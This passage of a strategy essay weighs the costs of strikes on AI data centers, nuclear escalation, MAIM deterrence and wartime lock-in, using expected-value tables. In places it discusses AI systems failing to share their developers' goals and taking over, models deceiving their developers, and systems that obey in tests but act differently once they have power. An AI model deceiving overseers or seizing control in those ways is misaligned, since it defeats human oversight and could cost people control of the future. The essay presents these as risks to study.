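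If industry kept running in several countries, the delay would more likely be 10 to 50 years. The lower end assumes that engineers escape and that Europe or East Asia keeps some of its suppliers. The upper end is closer to what a few farming countries might need if they had to train a new generation of engineers and build the whole supply chain themselves. These ranges are guesses based on history, and a study of which suppliers would survive could change them greatly.

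The formula for comparing delays with permanent losses gives the share of the AI-enabled future that each delay would destroy. This share doesn't include any chance of permanent loss.

| Cost of waiting per year (ρ) | 20-year delay | 50-year delay | 200-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018%, from averaging estimates of extinction risk | 0.4% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 86% |
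| 2.5%, for people alive today | 39% | 71% | 99% |

For people alive today, a collapse that lasts 200 years is as bad as one that lasts forever, since none of them would live to see it end. Someone who counts future generations would see a large difference. If each year of delay loses 0.018% of the future, a 200-year delay loses 3.5%, which is between the superforecasters' 2% chance of extinction after a nuclear catastrophe and the nuclear experts' 7%. At 0.1% a year or more, the loss from delay is larger than either. At Bostrom's one-billionth a year, even a one-in-a-million chance of permanent loss would outweigh the delay.

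The deaths would be an enormous loss whatever happened to AI. If each of five billion deaths were valued at $1 million, a tenth of the value Jones gives an American life, the loss would be $5,000 trillion. That is five times the $1,000 trillion that the earlier examples use for the whole AI-enabled future, although a larger or much longer-lasting future could be worth far more.

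## A limited strike that escalates to nuclear war

A limited strike on a rival's data centers could grow into a nuclear war. Even if the attacking government hopes only to delay the rival by a year or two and then stop, the rival may keep fighting. The expected harm of a limited strike therefore includes the chance of nuclear war.

Suppose that a strike delays AI by two years and has a 5% chance of leading to nuclear war, and that humanity has a 10% chance of never recovering from such a war. The chance of a permanent loss is then 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. If each year of delay loses 1% of the AI-enabled future, the two-year delay loses 2%, four times as much as the risk of permanent loss. If each year loses 0.01%, the delay loses 0.02%, and the risk of permanent loss is 25 times worse. The two are equally bad when each year of delay loses about 0.25%, close to the 0.22% a year that comes from a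 20% risk of extinction per century.

This sum leaves out the nuclear wars from which humanity recovers. They make up the other 4.5%, and they could delay AI by decades. The table includes them, with an assumed delay of 50 years.

| Cost of waiting per year (ρ) | Loss from the strike's two-year delay | Expected permanent loss after a nuclear war | Expected loss from a 50-year delay after a nuclear war |
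|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.02% |

Escalation now costs more than the strike's own delay in every row, though only slightly more at 1% a year.

All these inputs are illustrative. Ten percent is probably high for the chance that a nuclear war is unrecoverable, since Ord's estimate of the risk implies 1% to 3%. At 2%, the permanent loss in the table would fall from 0.5% to 0.1%. The 5% chance of escalation is harder to check. Delaney's figures for MAIM give a 40% chance that the United States would refuse to back down after effective Chinese sabotage. To produce 5%, one in eight of those confrontations would have to turn nuclear, and Delaney doesn't estimate that fraction. If half of them turned nuclear, the chance of escalation would be 20%, with four times the expected loss.

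The table also leaves out deaths. The largest war that Xia and colleagues modeled kills 360 million people before any famine. A 5% chance of that war amounts to 18 million expected deaths, about as many as in the First World War.

### Climbing a ladder without falling off

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states can keep such a conflict under control by escalating in steps, from spying and covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to missiles. They want governments to make the steps clear in advance, so nobody mistakes a warning for the start of a general war. They also want companies to build AI data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

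Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. In their view, a state that expects a rival to dominate it already has a motive to attack. Without agreed steps and some way of seeing what the other side is building, it might attack too early or by mistake. A state can also use a small act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far while there is still time to negotiate. Like Delaney, they think vague threats can deter. American generals, for example, have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid.

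Wildeford and Delaney point out that the same threat also makes the ladder dangerous. If the United States might answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons, even one of the lower steps could start a nuclear war. Delaney also notes that an attack on AI facilities may seem more serious than the attacker intended, because they are closely tied to the rest of the economy and to the military. A Chinese general might think of a data center in Virginia as an AI laboratory's equipment when an American general is using it to plan operations in the Pacific.

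Some of the options short of a missile strike may disappear. According to *Against racing to AGI*, AI could become so good at finding and fixing security flaws that cyberattacks on leading projects stop working, and better surveillance could prevent covert sabotage. A government that still wanted to stop its rival would then have only missiles left. It might also strike a building because it mistakenly believed that a rival was secretly training its most advanced AI there. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that an attacker can use cyberattacks instead of explosives. But weaker security also makes model weights easier to steal.

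The steps that could delay AI by two years are also the most likely to start a larger war. A hacker might ruin one training run, but delaying a superpower for years would probably require destroying several dozen sites. Delaney's list of possible Chinese attacks includes nuclear ones, which he considers the least likely. China could use small nuclear weapons against AI facilities, or explode larger ones high above the United States, where the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics and power grids across much of the country. But even a conventional attack could look nuclear at first. China designed its intercontinental missiles to carry nuclear warheads, so if it launched a few with conventional warheads, American officers would have about half an hour to guess which kind they carried.

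In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain why a government might take such a risk, reasoning from the beliefs of people who want to race. If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, Chinese leaders might see waiting as no safer than war. They could reasonably hope that the United States would not risk its own cities over a few data centers. A conventional strike or a cyberattack might tempt them more than a nuclear strike because it seems less likely to bring full retaliation. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly resorted to force, though players may be bolder than real leaders because they don't face real losses.

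Spying creates a similar dilemma. The United States can't stay far ahead if China can steal American research, but better security that stops the theft gives China more reason to attack.

An escalation ladder works best if each side would rather lose one confrontation than escalate further. But if both sides believe that the loser of the AI race also loses its independence, the country under attack has as much reason to keep fighting as its attacker had to start. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that neither has to lose, because both can slow down. Delaney agrees that the United States would be more willing to stop if China also limited its own AI. It would be much less willing if China bombed American data centers while building more of its own.

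*Against racing to AGI* does not settle whether MAIM or an unrestrained race carries the greater nuclear risk. A race is dangerous even if nobody bombs a data center. AI might learn to find missile submarines, which countries rely on to survive a first strike and retaliate. A government that feared losing them might launch on weaker evidence of an attack. AI could also speed up military decisions until leaders had too little time to make a phone call. Deterrence might postpone these dangers by slowing AI, but it relies on threatening a strike that could itself lead to nuclear war.

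### Reasons to doubt that anyone would strike

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote *Against racing to AGI* and later, with a third author, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The later paper gives more reasons to doubt that either superpower would start a war over AI. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. This would be dangerous if AI escaped human control, but it would also make them less likely to launch a strike.

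The paper's main counterexample is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. John F. Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, but AI is much harder to count or measure, so a president might never get evidence that clear. That uncertainty might make him hesitate, or lead both sides to believe they would win. A dispute over Taiwan could also turn into a war more easily if the United States and China were racing to build superintelligence. Delaney thinks that once they were fighting over Taiwan, attacks on data centers in the United States would seem less outlandish. A strike during such a war would probably be more likely to turn nuclear than one in peacetime.

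Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also consider war unlikely. But they find that a leading country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) than a trailing country is to attack to prevent a rival from getting one.

The United States was in a similar position in the early 1960s, when China was close to its first atomic bomb. Officials under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson considered bombing Chinese nuclear sites and sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together. In September 1964, Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb the next month. They held back even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. A similar attack on Chinese AI would be more dangerous because China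 now has that ability.

These are reasons to think a strike is unlikely, but they don't show that one would be safe. If a strike has a 2% chance of happening, and a 5% chance of leading to nuclear war if it does happen, the overall risk from this cause is 0.1%. But a leader deciding whether to order the strike should use the 5%. And if leaders hold back because they fear escalation, the rarity of strikes is partly a sign of how dangerous they are.

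Delaney recommends that Americans who prefer racing over MAIM threaten severe retaliation for a strike. Such a threat could affect both the chance of a strike and the chance that a strike turns nuclear. If it cut the first from 20% to 5% but raised the second from 5% to 20%, the overall risk of nuclear war would stay at 1%.

### When governments say they might use nuclear weapons

The nuclear powers' public statements differ most on whether they might use nuclear weapons first.

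| Country | Stated policy on attacks without nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| United States | The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilians and infrastructure. The 2022 review spoke of a "narrow range" of high-consequence attacks and of "extreme circumstances". |
| Russia | The policy of November 2024 allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also covers attacks on important state or military sites that would disrupt Russia's nuclear forces. |
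| China | China has promised since its first test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, under any circumstances. |

Britain and France also reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first in extreme cases, and neither defines those cases precisely.

American policy might therefore allow a nuclear response to a Chinese strike that destroyed dozens of American data centers, while Chinese policy would not allow one to an American strike on China's data centers. If both governments meant what they said, striking first would be safer for the United States than for China.

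But it would be reckless to rely on China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Katzke and Futerman note that China's growing nuclear arsenal has cast some doubt on it. In 2024, the Pentagon judged that China would probably consider using nuclear weapons if a conventional attack threatened the survival of its nuclear forces or did damage comparable to a nuclear strike. An attack on Chinese data centers with bombers and cruise missiles might have to destroy radars and air defenses first, and Chinese commanders could mistake that for the start of an attack on their nuclear missiles.

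Governments also word such policies to frighten their enemies, so they may not carry out every threat.

### Attacks on nuclear-armed countries in 2025

On May 7, 2025, India fired missiles at nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-held Kashmir. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, and both sides attacked with drones and missiles. India then hit several air bases, including one in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The fighting ended on May 10 after American officials called both governments, though India denies that the United States mediated. Neither country used nuclear weapons, though only India has promised not to use them first.

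Ukraine directly attacked Russia's nuclear forces on June 1, 2025. It had smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and launched them near air bases, one of them in eastern Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed half of those. The aircraft hit included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia could have argued that the attack met its published conditions for a nuclear response, but it answered with more missiles and drones against Ukrainian cities. Russia also did not use nuclear weapons after Ukrainian drones hit Yandex and Sberbank data centers in October 2026.

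These cases suggest that a country with nuclear weapons can absorb a serious attack without using them, and that a missile landing on its soil need not start a nuclear war. It is less clear how well they apply to a strike between the United States and China.

India and Pakistan had fought a small war in 1999 and exchanged air strikes in 2019, so each had some idea of what the other would tolerate. India said from the start that it was attacking militants and did not want to widen the fighting, which let both governments claim victory within four days. The United States and China have never attacked each other's home territory, and no outside power could press both to stop as the United States could with India and Pakistan. A campaign meant to delay superintelligence would also have to do lasting damage, and perhaps continue for years.

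Russia had been at war with Ukraine for more than three years, and one raid did not put it in danger of defeat. It could still retaliate against anyone with its submarines and land-based missiles. It could also punish Ukraine with conventional weapons, without fearing a nuclear reply. If China struck the United States, the American president would face an attacker with hundreds of nuclear warheads and would have to judge whether more attacks were coming.

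A short record is also weak evidence about small probabilities. By a loose count, nuclear-armed states have faced about ten serious attacks on their territory, including the border fighting between the Soviet Union and China in 1969, Iraq's missiles against Israel in 1991 and Iran's in 2025. None turned nuclear. If each had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten would stay conventional is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The record is therefore consistent with a 5% risk, and also with a risk close to zero. A 50% risk is much less plausible, since all ten attacks would then stay conventional only about once in a thousand times.

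### Yudkowsky's argument for accepting the risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks some risk of nuclear war is worth taking to prevent extinction by AI. In a 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he argued that humanity can't learn to build superintelligence safely by trial and error, because the first serious failure would leave nobody to try again. He called for an international ban on large AI training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data center from the air. He also wrote that they should treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange to enforce the ban. He later stressed that he was not proposing to use nuclear weapons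 first.

If Yudkowsky is right that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, his view that it would be worse than nuclear war is hard to dispute, because even the worst nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who might rebuild. But many people who share that view still reject the policy.

*Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy* ("x-risk" means existential risk) describes a scenario in which China gives the United States such an ultimatum. Americans would probably threaten to bomb China in return. They would also hide their data centers and speed up AI research at the expense of safety, hoping to find a defense against nuclear weapons. China would then have to back down or bomb Silicon Valley. The risk of nuclear war would have risen sharply, and the risk from AI might have too.

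The essay acknowledges that Yudkowsky was not proposing an ultimatum from one country. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes the air strikes as a way for a treaty's members to enforce it against a country that hasn't joined. If the United States and China had both signed, most of the remaining targets would be in countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, as Iraq couldn't when Israel bombed the Osirak reactor. But if either refused to sign, the treaty's members would face much the same choice as China in the imagined ultimatum.

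Even a broad coalition might bomb a country by mistake. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programs that inspectors later found Iraq had already given up, and a training run is easier to hide than a missile factory. The plan also depends on detecting dangerous AI projects in time to stop them. *Against racing to AGI* points out about MAIM that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers make the same progress without huge data centers. The coalition would then have to police smaller and smaller sites, with more chances of error.

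Much of the dispute is about how likely AI is to kill everyone. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* wrote that nearly everyone would call the proposals deranged if the risk were about 1%, and would want to ban AI if it were above 50%. The earlier formula shows why the starting risk matters. Let a be the chance that AI ends the future if nobody strikes, and a′ the chance after a strike. Counting only the loss of the future, the strike is worthwhile if

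(1 − a′)(1 − q)e^(−ρT) > 1 − a

With the two-year delay, q at 0.5% and ρ at 0.01%, a strike would have to remove about half of the risk from AI to be worthwhile if that risk were 1%, but only about 1/200 of it if the risk were 50%.

Counting the deaths from a nuclear war that humanity survives can change the result. In the earlier case, AI poses a 20% risk that safety research shrinks by a tenth each year. A two-year delay would cut that risk to 16.2%, saving about 300 million of 8 billion lives in expectation. A 5% chance of a nuclear war that killed five billion people would mean 250 million expected deaths, so the strike would save slightly more lives than it took. If little soot reached the upper atmosphere, so that the famine was smaller and the war killed 360 million, expected deaths would fall to 18 million. But if the fighting halved the speed of safety research, the delay would save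 only about 156 million lives, fewer than the 250 million expected deaths in the case with the larger famine.

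## A war that changes who controls AI or how safely it is built

A war could stay conventional, leave most factories standing and still deprive humanity of most of the future AI could bring. It might put one tyrant in permanent control of AI, or drive a frightened government to build a system it couldn't control. It might also leave countries bitter and distrustful, so that they set up bad institutions just as AI was making institutions harder to change.

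MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, offers a way to compare such losses with extinction. He separates the chance that humanity avoids extinction and similar disasters this century from the quality of the future if it does, measured as a share of the best future people could realistically achieve. He estimates the chance of survival at close to 80% or more and the quality at 10% or less. Multiplying 80% by 10% gives an expected value of 8%, and removing every threat to survival would raise that only to 10%. By the same arithmetic, a war that lowered the quality of the future from 10% to 7.5% would do as much harm as one that cut the chance of survival from 80% to 60%.

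The figure for quality is low because it is measured against MacAskill's best future, in which things go exceptionally well. Someone who thinks all rich and peaceful worlds are about equally good would see much less harm in a lasting change of government, though even they would probably make an exception for a permanent tyranny.

### A ruler nobody can remove

No tyranny has lasted forever. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every god except the sun disc Aten, but Egyptians gradually returned to the old gods after he died. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists the usual reasons governments fall: foreign enemies, the death of rulers, new technology that favors new values, and rebellion. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all of these if a single institution already dominated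 the world's economy and armed forces.

The institution would begin by recording its goals in a form that lasts. A written constitution leaves gaps because its drafters can't say how it applies to things nobody has invented yet. An AI system that had learned the founders' views in detail could fill those gaps. The institution could store identical copies of the system all over the world and use error-correcting codes to keep them from decaying, even over millions of years.

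The regime would then replace the people it depends on. A dictator needs soldiers, police and engineers, and regimes often fall when these people stop obeying. AI systems that shared the regime's goals could do their work and would have no reason to join a coup.

Those systems would have to keep learning about the world, which might change their goals. To guard against this, the regime could start up an untouched copy of the original system, tell it the facts and ask what it would decide. It could also reset its systems often, or have many of them vote on decisions. A very cautious regime might ban philosophy and halt technological progress.

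It would also have to watch everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, assigning a human-level AI to watch each of the world's 8 billion people would have cost $700 trillion a year, more than six times world output. In a world a thousand times richer, the same surveillance would cost less than 1% of output, even if chips never became cheaper.

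They conclude that such an institution could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. A stronger alien civilization would be the most likely thing to end it.

A war could give one country the dominance this argument starts from. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief that automated research will let the leading superpower disarm its rivals easily and then stay ahead indefinitely. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. A strike that delayed one superpower by a few years while the other kept its chips could create such a lead.

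The winner could acquire some of the tools of permanent rule after its victory. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government extends its hold on power faster than that hold weakens. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40. Wartime governments often already have emergency powers, censorship and extensive surveillance, so they would start with an advantage.

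Permanent rule need not be cruel. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people might want to make basic human rights permanent, and that some stability may be necessary to keep a worse system from taking over later. But Forethought considers people who fight their way to sole power more likely than average to be sadists, narcissists or psychopaths. They would also have nobody to argue with, so they might never discover that they were wrong about something important. Their subjects might not object, because most of them could be AI systems designed to approve of the regime.

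Victory by a democracy would be safer, but Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even a democratic country could become autocratic once its government no longer needed people to work or fight. An elected president who controlled a robot army would have less reason to leave office after losing an election.

### How such a ruler might fall

Finnveden and colleagues argue that permanent rule is feasible, but say little about how likely it is. Their argument assumes that the institution faces no serious rival, and few wars would leave the winner in that position. The loser might still have nuclear missiles on submarines, and other nuclear powers might have stayed out of the fighting. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence.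 Other analysts expect spies to copy any breakthrough before it becomes decisive.

The argument also assumes that the regime knows how to make AI share its goals, which no one can do reliably yet. Finnveden and colleagues expect that it will be possible with enough time, partly because a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods without fear of competition. But a government that had just won a war might not feel safe enough to go slowly. If it failed to make its AI systems share its goals, they would probably end up ruling in its place, and people would still permanently lose control of the future.

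Even well-made systems might drift, and Finnveden and colleagues say they can't rule out every possible cause. Voting among many copies catches random errors, but it wouldn't help if a shared flaw let the same bad argument mislead all of them. Finnveden and colleagues' main uncertainty about keeping opponents under control is cybersecurity, because one successful hack could do more damage in a world that depended on one central power.

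A year earlier, Holden Karnofsky had called permanent rule one of the weakest parts of his case that this century may be the most important in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* supplied much of the missing detail, but its argument is still about machines that nobody has built.

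If a regime fell after a century and its successors then shared the benefits of AI, the world would have suffered a long delay instead of a permanent loss. That delay would destroy 63% of the future's value if each year of waiting destroyed 1% of what remained, but only 1.8% if each year destroyed 0.018%.

### Hidden laboratories

A war with no clear winner could make AI more dangerous by changing who builds it. According to a warning published with the 2026 model of strikes on compute, a country that lost its data centers would probably spread its leading AI projects over protected sites and put them under military or intelligence control. It would also concentrate on AI powerful enough to defeat its attacker. The attacker might gain a few years, during which its rival would be building weapons in secret.

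Secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. Outside researchers can't test a model they don't know exists, and an employee who thinks it is unsafe may face prison for telling anyone. Safety research also competes with other work for the surviving chips. A general who expects another attack next month may not want to use a third of those chips to find out whether a model is deceiving its developers.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that national projects already have a motive to develop and deploy AI quickly for national advantage. Other countries might respond by racing and taking shortcuts on safety. An attack would increase this pressure on both sides, because the attacker would have to expect revenge.

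Iraq's nuclear program became harder to monitor in much the same way after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor. Iraq moved its work underground and hid its new facilities more carefully, according to Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* (2024). Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* finds that the raid also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by much. If he is right, Israel gained little time from a raid that made the program harder to monitor.

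Scattering AI work across many sites would also make a later treaty harder to enforce, since each side would suspect the other of having undeclared sites.

Government control would not necessarily make AI less safe. A single national project would have no domestic competitor to beat, and it could guard its model weights better than most companies do. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven protections for such a project, based on interviews with experts. It also recommends planning how to use automated researchers to improve safety as well as to make AI more powerful.

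The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, gives some support to both views. Its physicists took time to calculate whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, and concluded that it could not. But they had started because they feared Germany would get the bomb first, and they carried on after Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience, after he learned that Germany had no serious bomb program. A secret military project with thousands of staff may be hard to stop even when the original reason for haste has gone.

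### When war speeds research up

The Manhattan Project was also fast. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the United States tested a bomb six and a half years later. During the same war, the American government's Office of Scientific Research and Development paid universities and companies to work on radar, penicillin and many other technologies. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that the places and fields that received the most funding became centers of invention, with more patents and high-technology jobs until at least the 1970s.

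The economic historian Alexander Field argues that productivity in American manufacturing fell during the Second World War, as factories struggled to make unfamiliar products from scarce materials. But the government sped up the technologies it cared about most, and in a war between the United States and China, AI would probably be one of them. The government might pay for data centers that private investors had refused to finance, or give one laboratory most of the country's chips. If the fighting spared the chips, the war might not delay AI at all.

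A war that brings AI sooner could still lower the expected value of the future if it also makes AI more dangerous. Suppose that the future is worth $1,000 trillion if AI goes well, and that AI has a 20% chance of causing a permanent loss if the world stays at peace. Suppose also that a war would bring AI forward by two years but raise the risk to 25%. If the cost of waiting is 1% a year, the two years gained add about $15 trillion in expected value, while the extra risk removes $50 trillion. The gain exceeds the loss only if the cost of waiting is above 3.2% a year, which is more than Bostrom's figure of 2.5% for people now alive.

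If wartime research improved safety as much as it improved AI, the result would be much better. Armies don't want weapons that disobey them, so they would have reason to pay for some safety research. But they might be satisfied too early, because a system that follows orders in every test could still behave differently once it had the power to refuse them.

### What survivors build

A war could also damage the future through its effect on the people who survive it. MacAskill warns that a catastrophe that kills billions could destroy existing democracies, and he thinks the world is more democratic now than it would be if history ran again from an earlier point. He also expects the survivors to be less trusting, less cooperative and less open to new moral ideas.

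Such effects usually fade. French and German children born after 1945, for example, didn't grow up to fight each other. But the effects might last if AI arrived while people were still frightened. A government that set up AI surveillance in the second year of peace, when most voters wanted protection above all, might never take it down. So a war that postponed AI by 50 years could do less political damage than one that postponed it by two, because the people who eventually decided how to use AI would have grown up in peace.

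The settlement after the Second World War is the best evidence against this pessimism. The victors founded the United Nations, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank began work. A few years later, France, West Germany and four neighbors put their coal and steel industries under a shared authority, partly so that none of them could secretly prepare for war. That arrangement grew into the European Union, whose members have not fought one another since joining. West Germany, Italy and Japan became stable democracies, though their previous governments had started the war.

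Many people credit these institutions with preventing another world war, but nuclear weapons and American power may have done as much. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the peace since 1945 would have to last at least another century to be statistically distinguishable from luck. The postwar settlement also left eastern Europe under Soviet control for more than 40 years. The victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations, but within 20 years several of its members were dictatorships preparing for the next war.

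The negotiators of the 1940s failed on nuclear weapons, the closest thing to AI that they dealt with. In 1946, the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control and give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspections while the Americans still had a monopoly, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

A smaller war might lead to a better agreement on AI, since both sides would be frightened and still have a lot to lose. *How to Make the Future Better* points out that enemies can become partners. Egypt and Israel did in the late 1970s, after several wars. The paper also suggests that China might let the United States lead the development of superintelligence if the Americans credibly promised to share the benefits and respect Chinese sovereignty. But China would find that promise much harder to believe if the United States had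 just bombed its data centers.

A crisis that stops short of war can have the same good effect. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct communications link and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. But suffering does not always lead people to prepare better. MacAskill notes that the world is not much better prepared for another pandemic than it was before Covid-19, and that confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen.

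### Which wars are most likely to do this

The most worrying outcome is a lopsided one, in which one side keeps its chips and the other loses nearly all of them. The winner may then have years in which nobody can check what it does with AI. If both sides lose about the same number of chips, permanent rule by either becomes less likely, although both may keep racing in secret.

Countries outside the fighting can also limit the winner's power if the winner depends on them for chips. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that America's democratic allies take a larger part in the chip industry to prevent one country from controlling superintelligence. A war over Taiwan could have the opposite effect if it destroyed Taiwan's fabs and the United States rebuilt the industry in Arizona, because much of the world's bargaining power over chips would then move to the United States.

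A war shortly before AGI is more dangerous than the same war 30 years earlier, because trust has less time to return and the loser has less time to catch up. The danger also depends on how the war ends, because a ceasefire that leaves both governments expecting another attack gives them more reason to rush AI development and keep it secret than a settlement each side can verify.

None of this yields a reliable number. *Persistent Path-Dependence* comes closest to an estimate. It predicts that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty over how good the future will be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. But that figure covers every way this could happen, including peaceful ones. To get a figure for war, someone would have to estimate several steps that have never happened. The table uses guesses that a reasonable person might make about a superpower's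 victory.

| Step | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| The winner gains uncontested dominance | 5% | 50% |
| It then makes its rule permanent | 5% | 50% |
| Share of the future's value this destroys | 10% | 90% |
| Expected loss | 0.025% | 22.5% |
| Equally bad delay at ρ = 1% | 9 days | 25 years |

The high estimate is 900 times the low one, and no historical record can narrow the gap, because no government has ever had AGI. Even if people could see the future, they would disagree about the last step, because one person may see good order where another sees tyranny.

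The table also leaves out what would have happened without the war. If one country was going to dominate AI anyway, a war might only change which country did. A war could even improve the future if it stopped a dictator who was about to gain sole control of superintelligence. Governments on both sides would probably say they were fighting to prevent that.
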